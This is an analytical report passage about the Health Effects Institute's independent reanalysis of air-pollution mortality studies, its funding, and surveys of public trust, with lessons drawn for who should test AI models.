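Auditors first checked the original researchers' work for mistakes. They compared samples of the Six Cities data with the original questionnaires and death records, and found two wrong dates of death and two wrong causes of death in samples of 250. Answers about exposure to dust and fumes at work were less accurate, with discrepancies in about 6% of the questionnaires. In both studies the original researchers had also wrongly coded or left out a few people, but correcting this barely changed the results.

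Krewski's team then repeated the original calculations. It found a death rate 28% higher in the most polluted of the six cities, where the published figure was 26%, and 18% higher in the cancer society study, where the published figure was 17%. The team couldn't audit the cancer society study's pollution measurements, so it built its own set from historical records and got essentially the same answer.

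Getting the same answer from the same method shows that the researchers calculated correctly, but not that they chose the right method. The second part of the project therefore changed the assumptions. The team added exercise, lung function and marital status to the analysis. It also compared cities by income, climate, number of hospital beds and water hardness. The link between pollution and death remained after these changes.

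Some of the results were less comfortable for the EPA. The link between fine particles and death weakened when the team adjusted for sulfur dioxide, a gas that came mainly from coal-burning power plants. This suggested that particles might not be responsible for all the deaths the original studies had associated with them. The link also weakened when the team adjusted for similarities between neighboring cities. Ten cities in one region share weather, industries and habits, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated cities would. In the Six Cities data, the link dropped substantially but didn't disappear when the team adjusted for the general fall in pollution during the study.

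The team also found that the association was stronger among people who hadn't finished high school, which the original studies had not reported. HEI's review panel thought the adjustment for neighboring cities might have gone too far, since fine particles spread over whole regions. It also warned that no single study of this kind can prove that pollution causes death.

HEI put the sulfur dioxide result in the report's summary. A report written only to defend the EPA would probably have left it out or mentioned it in an appendix. Reporting it prominently gave readers more reason to believe the main conclusion, that the original studies were sound.

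### Who accepted the answer

The EPA accepted the results. Lester Grant, who directed its center for environmental assessment, said the new studies "very substantially confirm the original findings" and went a long way towards ending the controversy, according to California Healthline's *EPA Study Review Links Soot to Early Deaths*. The agency had a rule to defend, so the trade press is a slightly better guide to how the research was received. Truckinginfo, which serves an industry that runs on diesel, reported in its headline that the research was said to vindicate the EPA.

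The reanalysis didn't convince everyone. In Fox News' *The EPA's Secret Science*, Steven Milloy, a longtime critic of the agency, argued that the underlying data were poor. Volunteers had collected the cancer society's questionnaires, and the answers showed no difference in death rates between people who never exercised and those who exercised heavily, which is hard to believe. Milloy had a fair point about the limits of a reanalysis, since Krewski's team could check how the researchers had used the questionnaires but couldn't go back to 1982 and ask better questions. Still, poor data on exercise would explain the result only if people in dirtier cities exercised less, and the Six Cities researchers had also found a link in data they collected themselves.

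HEI's response to a mistake in another project is also good evidence of its honesty. In 2000 it published a Johns Hopkins study of daily deaths in 90 American cities. Two years later the researchers found that their software had exaggerated the effect of particle pollution on deaths. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that an increase of 10 micrograms of particles raised deaths from heart attacks and respiratory failure by about 0.2%, not 0.4%. HEI announced the correction even though it was likely to help the industry in its fight with the EPA.

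The dispute over the two older studies resumed in 2018, when the EPA, then under Scott Pruitt, proposed a rule that would limit its use of studies whose raw data weren't public. Enstrom (2018), an epidemiologist, supported the rule in a public comment that cited his own reanalysis of the cancer society's data, in which he had found no robust relationship between fine particles and deaths. The EPA finished a version of the rule in January 2021, and a federal court threw it out within weeks.

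Enstrom's result deserves some weight, since he worked with records from the same group of people. But Krewski's team had tried far more alternative analyses under outside supervision, and later research has mostly agreed with its findings. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes a 2017 study of Medicare records that found higher death rates even where pollution was below the legal limit. HEI helped pay for that study, so it wasn't wholly independent, but it used entirely separate data that other researchers can obtain.

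Critics were still complaining of "secret science" in 2018, after HEI had arranged for outsiders to examine the data. The reanalysis could reassure people who were willing to trust a well-chosen team, but not those who insisted on seeing the records themselves. Some opponents would probably have rejected any result that supported the rule. Inside Climate News describes an effort by groups allied with the fossil fuel and tobacco industries to discredit the research. Classified AI tests will have similar critics, and an independent review can win over only those who are willing to trust the reviewers.

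### Less money from the EPA

HEI's funding is no longer so evenly balanced. The EPA gave it $25 million for each of the five-year periods beginning in 2010, 2015 and 2020. The last of these grants ended in March 2025, and the next didn't begin until September. The new grant is worth $15 million over five years, a cut of 40%.

According to the institute's accounts, its revenue from EPA grants for its air pollution program fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributed about $5.25 million, almost the same as the year before. Part of the fall may be because the old grant ran out three months before the end of the financial year. But if industry keeps paying at this rate and the new EPA grant is spread evenly, the EPA will provide only about 36% of the combined funding from the agency and industry.

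That doesn't mean the carmakers now control HEI, because they still don't appoint its committees, and the EPA also paid the institute $5.1 million that year under separate contracts for energy research, mainly on oil and gas. However, the institute is less protected than it used to be if the companies threaten to leave. It also ran a deficit of about $2.5 million that year, after one of $2.2 million the year before.

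The EPA has meanwhile reduced its own use of health research. In 2025 it broke up its research office, which some of the industry's allies welcomed, according to E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence*. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported that the agency would stop calculating the monetary value of better health when it sets pollution limits. Neither decision was about HEI, and the EPA renewed HEI's grant. But an institute that exists to inform regulators loses much of its influence when the main regulator gives health benefits less weight, however well the institute's committees work.

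### How people judge a partnership with industry

The scientists, officials and lobbyists who argued about the reanalysis knew how HEI worked, but most people have never heard of it. Experiments give some idea of how the public would react to a similar body.

Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Conflict of Interest in Health Science Partnerships*, asked volunteers to judge a proposed study of the health risks of genetically modified food or trans fats. The possible partners in the study were a university, a government agency, a nongovernmental organization and a large food company. The researchers showed each volunteer one of the 15 possible teams, from a single partner to all four, chosen at random, so differences between the groups' average answers should mostly reflect the partners.

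Volunteers thought a team that included the company was less likely to consider all the evidence and listen to different views, and they were less willing to treat its results as a legitimate source of knowledge. When they described the partnership in their own words, roughly three-quarters of those whose team included the company said something negative, compared with just over a quarter of the others. The researchers had deliberately picked a company with a fairly good reputation.

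The other partners did little to repair this. A nongovernmental organization helped slightly, while a government agency made no real difference. That is discouraging for joint AI testing, because officials and companies often present government involvement as a reason to trust the result.

Besley, Zahry and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, tested whether safeguards could make research with an industry partner seem fairer. They ran two experiments on an imaginary study of trans fats. The safeguards were keeping the university researchers at arm's length from the other partners, appointing an independent board to oversee the project, and making all the data public. In the first experiment, with 1,263 people, an industry partner made the study seem much less fair, and any one safeguard made only a small difference. In the second, with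 1,076 people, combining two or three safeguards added little.

HEI uses some form of all three. Taken at face value, the experiments suggest that its careful design would hardly impress a stranger.

These findings have limits. The volunteers read a short description of a project that didn't exist, and a promise of independence is easy to make. HEI has published unwelcome results, and an experiment of this kind can't show how much such a record affects trust. Food is also a different subject from AI. People may feel more or less strongly about a food company studying what they eat than about a software company helping the government look for security flaws.

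The experiments also measured how fair a study seemed, not how fair it was. An independent board may stop a company from withholding a bad result even if nobody outside notices the board. Most people never judge research directly but hear about it from doctors, journalists, officials and campaigners, some of whom check who chose the researchers and whether anyone could block publication. HEI's safeguards probably help mainly by persuading the people who check.

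### Whom people want to test AI

Gallup's *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) surveyed more than 3,000 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank. When asked who should run safety tests on AI, 72% chose independent experts, far more than chose the government or AI companies.

"Independent experts" sounds good to almost everyone, but someone who pictures a university professor might feel differently about a private firm that also sells services to AI companies. The answer shows which quality people value in a tester, but not which existing tester they would accept.

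Americans have limited confidence in both the government and AI companies, which do most of the testing now. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and found that 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. These figures don't show that people trust companies more, because the questions were about different jobs. A person could think the government too slow to write good rules but honest enough to run a test.

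Confidence in the government also depends on who is running it. In another Pew survey, from spring 2025, just over half of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with just over a third of Democrats. A testing center that reports to the White House may gain some people's trust and lose other people's at each election, even if its methods stay the same. HEI's founders avoided some of this problem by keeping both sponsors off the board.

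British people also seem to want public oversight. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in Britain. More than three-quarters said it was important for the government or independent regulators, not private companies alone, to oversee AI safety. The AI Security Institute partly meets that wish, but it has no regulatory powers.

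Testers still face a wary public. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. People who think AI is moving too fast may welcome more testing, but they may also suspect that any test a model passes was too easy.

None of these surveys can settle which kind of testing body deserves support. Very few people could probably name CAISSI or the Frontier Model Forum, let alone explain how a research agreement with a federal laboratory differs from an industry consortium. People who say they distrust AI companies or the government are therefore not judging the Forum's membership rules or NNSA's nuclear tests, which most people don't know about. The surveys from 2024 and 2025 also predate the government's order against Anthropic's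 models and the halt in CAISSI's public reports, either of which could have changed some minds.

Better evidence would be fairly cheap to get. Researchers could write one realistic test report on an AI model and show it to several thousand people, telling some that it came from a government institute, others that it came from a company consortium, and others that it came from a federal research center. They could also vary whether the tester named the model, whether the company could review the draft, and whether the result was good or bad. The result may matter most, because people have more reason to believe a company-funded tester when it fails its sponsor's product than when it passes it.
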